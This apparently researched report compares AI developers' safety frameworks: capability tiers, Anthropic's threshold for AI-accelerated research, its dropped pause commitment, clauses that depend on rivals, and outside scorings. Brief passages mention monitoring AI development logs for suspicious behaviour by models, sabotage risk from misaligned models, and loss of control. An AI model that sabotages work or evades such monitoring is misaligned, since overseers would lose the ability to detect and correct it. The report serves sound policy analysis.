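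METR's baseline could make its estimate too low or too high. Anthropic's threshold compares today's pace with periods when AI contributed little to research, but AI tools were already in use during METR's baseline period. If those tools had already sped up progress, METR's figure understates the acceleration the threshold is meant to capture. If progress was faster over an earlier run of three Anthropic model generations, the figure overstates it.

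In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in a prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the prospectus to say it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner, whose newsletter credits a bot as co-author, quotes both versions and found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page.

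Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the acceleration condition if it expects progress to double, whatever any single model can do.

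Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going some months ago, so a company that waits for them may act too late. OpenAI's lagging indicator has this weakness because it requires a fivefold pace to have already lasted for months. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and METR's list of redacted material includes forecasts for future models.

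### Whether the other companies would agree

Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found a 1.9-fold acceleration in their own laboratories. OpenAI's example implies that a model generation took about 20 weeks in 2024 and would take four at the Critical pace. A 1.9-fold acceleration would cut that to about ten and a half weeks, so OpenAI would still be well short of its lagging indicator. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether nearly doubling the rate of progress is "substantial", and it would be hard to argue that it isn't if AI was the cause.

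OpenAI's Critical threshold is higher than Anthropic's threshold but has stricter consequences, since OpenAI would have to halt further development of the model, as in biology and cyber. Crossing Anthropic's threshold mostly commits the company to plans such as ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and AI systems that search those logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. A careful developer might prefer an early threshold with mild consequences, followed by a later one with severe consequences. Neither company has quite that. OpenAI comes closer, but its early threshold requires little beyond security controls.

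Anthropic's policy also requires outside review of a Risk Report that is heavily redacted and covers "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross this threshold. Anthropic says it has met the threshold, but its November determination was about its rate of progress, and it said its newest released model had not met the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable, and the requirement may not yet apply.

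Anthropic has taken some steps that version 3.4 doesn't require. It delayed the initial training of its next major model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The delay came about three weeks after the determination, but Anthropic has not linked it to the threshold in the statements reported so far. It said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research.

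The same article quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". But Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a formal determination that its acceleration level has been reached.

### What outsiders could check

METR's assessment gave outsiders a better view of Anthropic than they have of any other developer. The reviewers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data on efficiency and computing power, internal surveys and the results of about 15 staff interviews. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they submitted a report of roughly 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

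Readers can't easily replace that evidence with tests of their own. thezvi points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a jump when the Mythos models arrived. The steeper trend is clear only when the internal models are included. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promises a company report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. The security argument has some force, but it would justify withholding methods more readily than withholding the forecasts that the determination rests on.

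According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, suggests basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures a model's general ability, not the speed of research, so it could show that a model had become more capable but not whether AI had done the research behind the improvement.

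OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time to help establish the measure. But the figures come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become a much better researcher while its perplexity stayed the same.

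## Matching the tiers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A crosswalk is a table that matches one developer's tiers with another's. Two tiers match only if the same models would reach both and the developers would then have similar duties, so tiers with similar descriptions may not match. For example, Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical tier both cover models that could help create a new pandemic agent, but only OpenAI's tier requires the company to halt development.

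Thresholds can also match in only one direction. A laboratory that met OpenAI's fivefold lagging indicator for self-improvement would almost certainly meet Anthropic's twofold acceleration threshold, but one that met Anthropic's might not meet OpenAI's.

### The crosswalk

The table uses three ratings:

- **Close:** nearly all the same models would reach both tiers, and the duties are similar.
- **Partial:** the tiers concern the same danger, but some plausible models would reach only one of them, or the duties differ.
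- **No counterpart:** one of the two developers has no tier for that danger at about that level.

The ratings are based on the wording of Anthropic's version 3.4 (8 July 2026), OpenAI's Version 2 (15 April 2025) and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 (September 2025). A developer's judgement of its own models against a rival's thresholds would be a better test, but no developer appears to have published one.

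| Danger | Tiers (Anthropic; OpenAI; Google DeepMind) | Anthropic and OpenAI | OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | CB-1; High; CBRN uplift level 1 | Close | Partial: only Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm | Partial: only Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm |
| New biological and chemical weapons | CB-2; Critical; none | Partial: very different duties | No counterpart | No counterpart |
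| Cyberattack, lower tier | None; High; Cyber uplift level 1 | No counterpart | Partial: only Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm | No counterpart |
| Cyberattack, upper tier | None; Critical; none | No counterpart | No counterpart | Neither has one |
| AI that assists researchers | None; High; none | No counterpart | No counterpart | Neither has one |
| AI that speeds up progress | Acceleration route; Critical, lagging indicator; acceleration level | Partial: twofold against fivefold | Partial: fivefold against "substantially" | Partial: twofold against "substantially" |
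| AI that replaces researchers | Substitution route; Critical, leading indicator; automation level | Partial: OpenAI requires superhuman ability | Partial: OpenAI requires superhuman ability | Partial: different cost limits and duties |

The only close match is between CB-1 and OpenAI's High tier in biology. Both concern people with basic scientific training, and both companies respond with security controls and safeguards against misuse of the released model. Only an unusual model would meet one threshold but not the other, such as one that helped novices make a biological agent but not deploy it.

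Anthropic's substitution route and Google DeepMind's automation level describe nearly the same ability, since both concern models that could do the work of the company's own AI researchers. But their cost limits differ, so models that did this work at four times the cost of the staff would meet only Anthropic's threshold.

OpenAI's High tier for self-improvement is the hardest to match. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is the closest, but it requires AI progress to have sped up. Giving every researcher a capable assistant might not speed it up if the company lacks the computing power to test all the new ideas.

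### Why "ASL-3 equals High" misleads

ASL-3 is a set of safeguards and High is a level of capability, so they aren't equivalent, even though Anthropic applies ASL-3 protections at CB-1, which closely matches High in biology. Anthropic's use of ASL-3 for a model doesn't establish what the model can do, because the company may have applied it only as a precaution.

Some of the confusion comes from Anthropic's first policy, in which "ASL" could refer to models as well as safeguards. The company restricted the term to safeguards in October 2024, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its policy.

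Even after that change, ASL-3 covered more than one ability. Version 2.2 (14 May 2025) required ASL-3 security for models that could help novices make weapons and for models that could do an entry-level AI researcher's job. Under version 3.4, ASL-3 protections are the minimum at both CB-1 and CB-2. ASL-3 therefore covers abilities that OpenAI divides between High and Critical. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattack, so a High rating from OpenAI in that area has no matching ASL.

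Readers also cannot treat ASL-4 as equivalent to OpenAI's Critical tier. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards and that the 2026 rewrite no longer mentions them. According to Appendix B of RSP version 3.4, Anthropic still uses ASLs to describe its current protections. For future models, it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must argue and which attackers the argument should cover.

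Anthropic's CB-1 threshold marks roughly the same level of biological capability as OpenAI's High, and Anthropic's ASL-3 roughly corresponds to the safeguards that OpenAI requires for a High model.

### Shared names for different levels

Microsoft and OpenAI both use the names High and Critical, but they define them differently. Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it can give a low-skilled person significant help with a known biological agent. OpenAI rates roughly the same ability High, so the two companies could accurately give the same model different ratings.

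Meta's high level covers models that help someone towards a threat scenario but are not enough to bring it about. A model that lets novices produce a known pathogen does more than that, so OpenAI's High could correspond to Meta's critical level, provided that no other model gives the same help.

Numbers can mislead too. Google DeepMind's CBRN uplift level 1 sounds like the bottom of a ladder, but the company has no level 2.

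### The duties attached to each tier

OpenAI links its duties to its tiers most directly. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a High model to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and a Critical model to have them during development as well. OpenAI decides what is sufficient. A Critical rating doesn't rule out release, since in September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards met this standard. Those safeguards included training Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorized activity. OpenAI also planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

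More recently, OpenAI has announced requirements that don't depend on any tier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's aspiration is for this to be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review to move from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before outside release. These reviews are not yet part of the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI keeps them, a model's tier will reveal less about how the company treats it, because even a model below High has to pass a review.

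Google DeepMind links two kinds of measures to a threshold. Security measures protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft, while deployment measures limit what users can do with it. Once a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company prepares a safety case before releasing it externally. For its AI research thresholds, version 3.0 extends this review to large-scale internal use, where a model could do harm without being released.

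The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry is widest for automated research. Anthropic plans security projects and logs for itself, but recommends that developers also show that even insiders with the highest access could not get significant help from the models in causing a catastrophe. These controls would cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO" (version 3.4, 8 July 2026). Anthropic commits to working towards them, but not to having them in place before it trains or uses the model.

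For protection against theft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to security levels devised by RAND. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. organized cybercriminals and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state hacking groups
5. those groups' highest-priority operations

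| Ability | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people of modest skill or means make weapons | Level 2 | ASL-3 security |
| Replacing world-leading weapons specialists | Level 2, because it has no higher tier | ASL-3 or stronger planned; roughly level 4 recommended |
| Greatly speeding up AI progress | Level 3 | Security research planned; roughly level 4 recommended |
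| Replacing AI researchers | Level 4 | Security research planned; roughly level 4 recommended |

Level 2 is reasonable for a threshold about people with low to medium resources, who are unlikely to attempt a sophisticated theft. It is much less reasonable for a model that could replace a leading weapons specialist, because a state might well try to steal it.

ASL-3 security doesn't correspond exactly to any RAND level. It falls short of level 3 in one respect, because since May 2025 it has excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers. Anthropic explained that novices were more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing a model's safeguards than by using stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, considers level 5 unachievable at present.

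### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In version 3.0 of its framework (24 February 2026), Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back models whose risks it could not keep acceptable. The commitment already had exceptions, and Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, trace how those exceptions grew.

The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then urge the US government to regulate. From then on, the commitment to pause depended on what competitors did, although the condition was in a footnote and many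 readers took the commitment to be firm.

Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to strong safeguards by default and could weaken them if its rivals were careless. It now commits to modest safeguards and promises stronger ones if its rivals are careful or far behind. The change did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it better than the alternatives. If Anthropic had retained the promise and honoured it, the company might have fallen behind less careful developers. If it had retained the promise but used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Dropping the promise at least allowed it to be open about what it would do.

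They also relay Anthropic's argument that burdensome duties discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold. Some evidence suggests that this pressure was real. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its entry-level researcher threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult".

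Version 3.0 removed that threshold, and with it the duty to make a case about the risks from misaligned models. A critic could reasonably say that Anthropic escaped this duty just as it was about to apply, although the company had already taken on part of it voluntarily. It had promised reports on sabotage risk for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

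The strongest reason to regret the change is that a public promise made it harder for Anthropic to release a model without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments and might have prompted them to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but defends going ahead is unlikely to have the same effect. They also note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining unconditional commitments.

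### Clauses about rivals

All three companies have written clauses that let their duties depend on other developers.

| | What can change the duty | Direction | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Appendix A, version 3.4 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Up | The promises to delay cover only models over the automated research threshold |
| OpenAI, Version 2 | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Down | OpenAI must confirm the change, announce its adjustment, avoid meaningfully raising overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
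| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Whether other developers adopt similar protocols | Down | No specific conditions |

Google DeepMind argues that some measures do society little good unless every relevant developer takes them. It therefore recommends them to the industry and warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. Anthropic's position in 2026 is close to this, but Google DeepMind took its position earlier and drew less attention.

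Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply to a model that met CB-2 but not the automated research threshold, however far ahead of its competitors Anthropic was. Under a third clause, which covers other risks, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

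The conditions for delay are also hard to meet. One requires strong evidence of safety from every competitor with a highly capable model. If there were five such competitors and each independently had an 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would do so is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. A single careless or secretive company is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

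The other promise applies when Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and no competitor is close. Its determination of 10 November 2026 may meet the first condition, because the company based it on what it expects from future models. But Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. With rivals that close, Anthropic would struggle to show that none of them would soon have such a model. Zinner reports that the company is still "evaluating the implications" of its determination.

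### Whether a lone pause makes the world safer

Anthropic's case for conditional duties is that a careful developer who stops alone may leave the world less safe. A lone pause removes the risk, *r*, that the developer's next model would have added. It also gives up whatever reduction in risk, *b*, the developer would have achieved by staying at the frontier, for example through safety research or influence on policy. Going ahead is safer only if

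b > r

Nobody has measured either quantity. The argument is most plausible when careless rivals are close behind, since they will soon build a similar model anyway, but it is weakest when the careful developer is in the lead, because its rivals may be hurrying to catch up. Anthropic partly concedes this point by promising to delay when it has a clear lead.

The developer also has a commercial interest in overestimating *b*. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, who works at the advocacy group Encode, criticized Anthropic for, among other things, withdrawing its unilateral commitments and commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that accepts that comment as a general rule can justify almost any release. Amodei replied by listing costly decisions, including strict filters on biology and the delay of Claude Mythos.

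Anthropic has added a check on this bias. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' systems, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has oversight powers, must approve the Risk Report. When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, it must also explain how its models compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation.

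A deeper objection is that one company's use of its clause can justify another's. Suppose a developer with no such clause releases a model at OpenAI's High level in biology with weak safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its own safeguards, as long as they remained somewhat stronger than that developer's and the change added little to the overall risk. The worse the other developer's safeguards are, the less risk OpenAI's change adds, because people who want dangerous help can already get it elsewhere. Google DeepMind could then point to two companies that had not adopted similar protocols. If the two companies' models were also highly capable, Anthropic could no longer say that all its competitors had strong safeguards, and its promise to match them would lapse. Safeguards would then have weakened across the industry without any company violating its framework.

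OpenAI's clause offers some protection against such a decline, because if two companies both adopted it, neither could cite the other to justify becoming the less protective of the two. The decline would have to start with a developer that had no such rule. Anthropic also has a minimum, since it plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever other developers do. Google DeepMind's statement includes no similar limit.

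None of the three companies appears to have publicly invoked its clause to weaken a safeguard. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and has acknowledged that the pause hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Mathur reports that Anthropic used its delay of at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its next model, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. A developer can evidently withstand stopping alone for a few weeks, but no one has tested whether it could do so for six months, long enough for its closest rivals to overtake it.

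OpenAI and Anthropic now both want rules that would also bind their competitors. OpenAI proposes common capability thresholds, so that developers who wait for adequate safeguards don't fall behind those who don't. Anthropic's Amodei wants regulators to have the power to block training, internal use or release when they find the risk unacceptable. Williams and Freund had argued in the spring that Anthropic's own reasoning required it to push harder for regulation, because if the company can't be expected to pause alone, someone else has to be able to make everyone pause.

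## What outside comparisons of the frameworks have counted and scored

Several outside groups have compared the frameworks, but none set out to test whether two companies' thresholds are set at the same level of danger. A comparison can measure at least four things: whether a framework contains an element such as a capability threshold, whether that element means the same thing in two frameworks, how strict it is, and whether outsiders can check that the company follows it.

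If two frameworks both have a threshold, or even word it identically, that is weak evidence that they set it at the same level or test for it in the same way. Suppose two companies each promise stronger safeguards for any model that gives novices "significant help" with a biological weapon. One may take "significant" to mean a doubled chance of success and the other a tenfold chance, and both may keep their tests private. A study that counted thresholds would still record a match.

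### METR's count of shared elements

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* began in August 2024 as a comparison of three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR revised it that November and again in March 2025, and by December 2025 it covered twelve policies. METR lists which policies contain each of nine elements and prints the relevant passages side by side, but doesn't give scores.

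| Element | Policies with it, out of 12 | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
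| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Nine companies set capability thresholds and nine say when they would halt deployment, but the two groups differ. Magic is only in the first group and Naver only in the second. NVIDIA has conditions for halting development but no capability threshold that might trigger them.

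Six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This is unsurprising for the first three, because METR started its list from what their policies had in common. METR also originally proposed this kind of policy, so the list may partly reflect its own view of what one should contain.

METR counts nine policies with thresholds, including xAI's, although xAI's numerical conditions don't measure dangerous ability. A definition that required thresholds to measure it would reduce the count to eight. METR also lists cyber operations among the threats that Anthropic's version 2.2 (14 May 2025) covers, although Anthropic had only promised to investigate them. Both entries are accurate because METR was recording what each policy mentions. METR had already cautioned in its March 2025 edition that each policy "is unique" and that some differ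 substantially.

An update to the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by experts from many countries, is also descriptive. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year, and that frameworks commonly include model evaluations, capability thresholds, security measures and mitigations. They also found that many frameworks don't explicitly connect capabilities with real-world harm, so the level of risk a company accepts is often implicit in what it does at a threshold, such as restricting access or delaying a release. If so, readers comparing two companies' risk tolerance have to infer it from their safeguards.

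### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and took their standard from a proposal by SaferAI's founder and others that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. For each of the 780 scores, they published their reasoning, supporting quotations and a suggestion for improvement.

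Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any company for each criterion. If one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 0% and 80%, each would average 40%, but the ceiling would be 80%.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
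|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Thresholds fall under risk analysis and evaluation. A company that adopted the best practice from every framework would score only 39% in this category, the lowest such score of any category. In governance, it could get most of what it needs from its rivals' frameworks.

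SaferAI's standard asks a company to first state its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest chance of a given harm that it will accept. The company should then choose a measurable sign that a model is becoming dangerous and a measurable level of protection required once that sign appears. For example, if a model can do a certain task, its safeguards must block a certain share of attempts to misuse it. Finally, the company should explain why that protection would keep the risk within its tolerance.

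Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues would accept a qualitative condition if someone could measure it, but they object to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" that come with no measurable condition. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its February 2025 framework, saying they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but it doesn't justify a threshold that is hard to check. Meta's threshold for breaking into a well-protected corporate network, for example, contains no number and is still fairly easy to test.

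Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody has yet identified. For loss of control, they tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than protections they would apply.

Counts and scores can differ widely on accountability. METR found it in all twelve policies, but the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%. Only Anthropic, at 75%, described a similar position in detail. Seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. A company that intends to be accountable can appear in METR's count without giving anyone the job of enforcing its policy.

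Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in a field this new, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is reckless. They also acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were. The overall score also depends on their weights, and a company could raise it by appointing a risk executive without changing its capability thresholds.

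### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on much more than their frameworks. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, whistleblowing and information sharing. Seven outside experts assigned the grades, though not all of them graded every area. They chose their own weights within each area, and the institute averaged the results.

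On safety frameworks, the experts gave Anthropic B−, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C, Meta C− and xAI D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework but received D−, only one step below xAI, which has published one, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral, which also have no framework, failed.

xAI's grade is notable because the panel's main complaint about thresholds was that they are rarely quantitative, and xAI's are among the few that are. But the institute's evidence sheet notes that xAI doesn't connect its numbers to particular threat scenarios or to particular safeguards. It also found no defined decision-making authority or oversight body, and one reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". OpenAI has roughly the opposite problem. Its tiers come with matching safeguards, but its framework gives no clear mapping from the tiers to specific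 tests.

The evidence sheet also shows how frameworks can share an element without sharing its meaning. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have each put figures on the harm they want to prevent:

- OpenAI's Version 2 (15 April 2025) refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- xAI's framework (20 August 2025) refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.
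- Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026), a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, refers to more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage.

An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would be large enough to count as severe harm under xAI's framework and Anthropic's compliance document, but not under OpenAI's framework. If a study scored companies only on whether they had quantified severe harm, all three would get credit.

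### Where the rankings agree and differ

The table compares the five companies that appear in all the rankings. Its SaferAI scores come from press reports of an earlier round of ratings in 2025. Anthropic scored 35% in that round, one point higher than in the December study.

| Company | METR, December 2025: elements present | SaferAI, earlier 2025 round | Future of Life Institute, frameworks, 2026 | Future of Life Institute, overall score, 2026 |
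|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 of 9 | 35% | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 9 of 9 | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 9 of 9 | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | 9 of 9 | 22% | C− | 1.32 |
| xAI | 6 of 9 | 18% | D | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second in both sets of scores, and xAI comes last of the five. METR's count doesn't distinguish the top four because their frameworks all contain all nine elements. Cohere's framework contains the fewest, four, and has the lowest score in SaferAI's December study.

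The main disagreement is over Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead in its earlier round. Its founder, Siméon Campos, reportedly said that Google scored relatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. The Future of Life Institute gives separate credit for research and for conduct, which helps explain why it puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall but only one step ahead on frameworks. The remaining difference is small, and changes to the frameworks or different reviewers could explain it.

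xAI's position also depends on what is being measured. Among the institute's nine companies, it ranks fifth for its framework and seventh overall. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework of their own, finish above it because xAI failed on current harms, where reviewers criticized its Grok chatbot for generating sexual images of minors.

Agreement between the two sets of scores is weaker support for the ranking than it appears, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. The wider group of assessors is also small. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote the December study and helped write the International AI Safety Report's update, and he and Robert Trager, a member of the institute's panel, both co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Their conclusions may well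 be right, but these studies do not confirm them independently.

None of the rankings measures whether companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organizations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether documented controls matched real-world results. METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 came much closer to verification, but it covered only one threshold at one company, and METR finished it months after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

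### Results that the 2026 revisions have overtaken

METR and SaferAI both finished their studies before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. In its December edition, METR counts Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting development, based on version 2.2 of the policy. METR could reasonably still count the conditional promises in Anthropic's current policy. The total would then remain eight, even though Anthropic's commitment had become much weaker.

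METR credits Version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute objected that OpenAI's version lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions. Both accounts can be correct, because METR recorded whether the conditions were present, while the reviewers judged how much they required.

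Three changes since December 2025 affect the thresholds themselves:

- **Anthropic:** The Frontier Compliance Framework has two cyberattack tiers, one for meaningful assistance and one for fully autonomous operations. So it is only the Responsible Scaling Policy that has no cyber threshold. The compliance document mainly covers models that Anthropic releases externally, so its scope is narrower than that of OpenAI's Critical tier.
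- **Google DeepMind:** Version 3.1 (17 April 2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One of them concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which gives the company a tier below CBRN uplift level 1.
- **Meta:** Version 2 of its Advanced AI Scaling Framework (7 April 2026) covers loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattack. A model is now high-risk if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. It is critical if continued development could do so, or if deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. The first route to critical doesn't depend on whether a rival's model offers the same help.

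Meta's new framework also uses cyber benchmark scores to help decide whether a model is high-risk, but it discloses no specific performance thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The institute's reviewers praised the framework's threat analysis but called its treatment of those weapons inadequate.

The institute's grades are already slightly out of date. Its evidence sheet lists version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, but version 3.3 replaced it on 26 May, eight days before the evidence cutoff. Anthropic's B− therefore doesn't reflect the rewritten threshold for novel weapons.

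METR does not appear to have published an edition later than December 2025. The institute reports that SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026, so the 34% and 18% figures describe the 2025 frameworks. The institute publishes its index twice a year, and the previous winter edition came out in December.

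## Converting different thresholds into a common quantity

If someone could restate each threshold as expected harm, in deaths or dollars of damage a year, we could tell whether two thresholds mark the same level of danger, which counts and scores can't show. American aviation rules already work this way, allowing failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours.

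In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues argue for a common unit because a company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may unintentionally tolerate far more danger in one area than in another. But they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to decide whether a company releases a model. They recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They also warn that a company required to stay below a risk figure has an incentive to produce low estimates.

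### From test scores to estimates of harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to turn a model's test scores into an estimate of harm:

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success at each step, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without AI.
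4. Choose tests whose scores indicate how much a model could change them.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if a model could do test tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by sampling repeatedly from the experts' ranges, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

The result is a range, such as a 90% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion.

The estimates depend heavily on expert judgment. Experts may be asked to assume that a certain coding task is the hardest a model can reliably do, and then judge how likely a criminal group using that model is to develop a particular piece of malware. They answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) had nine cybersecurity experts do this for one scenario. It also used language models to produce estimates at scale, which one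 human expert checked for implausible values.

The tests can also become obsolete quickly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) names the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench as the main indicators for cyber risk models of this kind. By July 2026, the best models were solving about 93% of Cybench, so it could no longer distinguish between them.

### The sum for cyberattack

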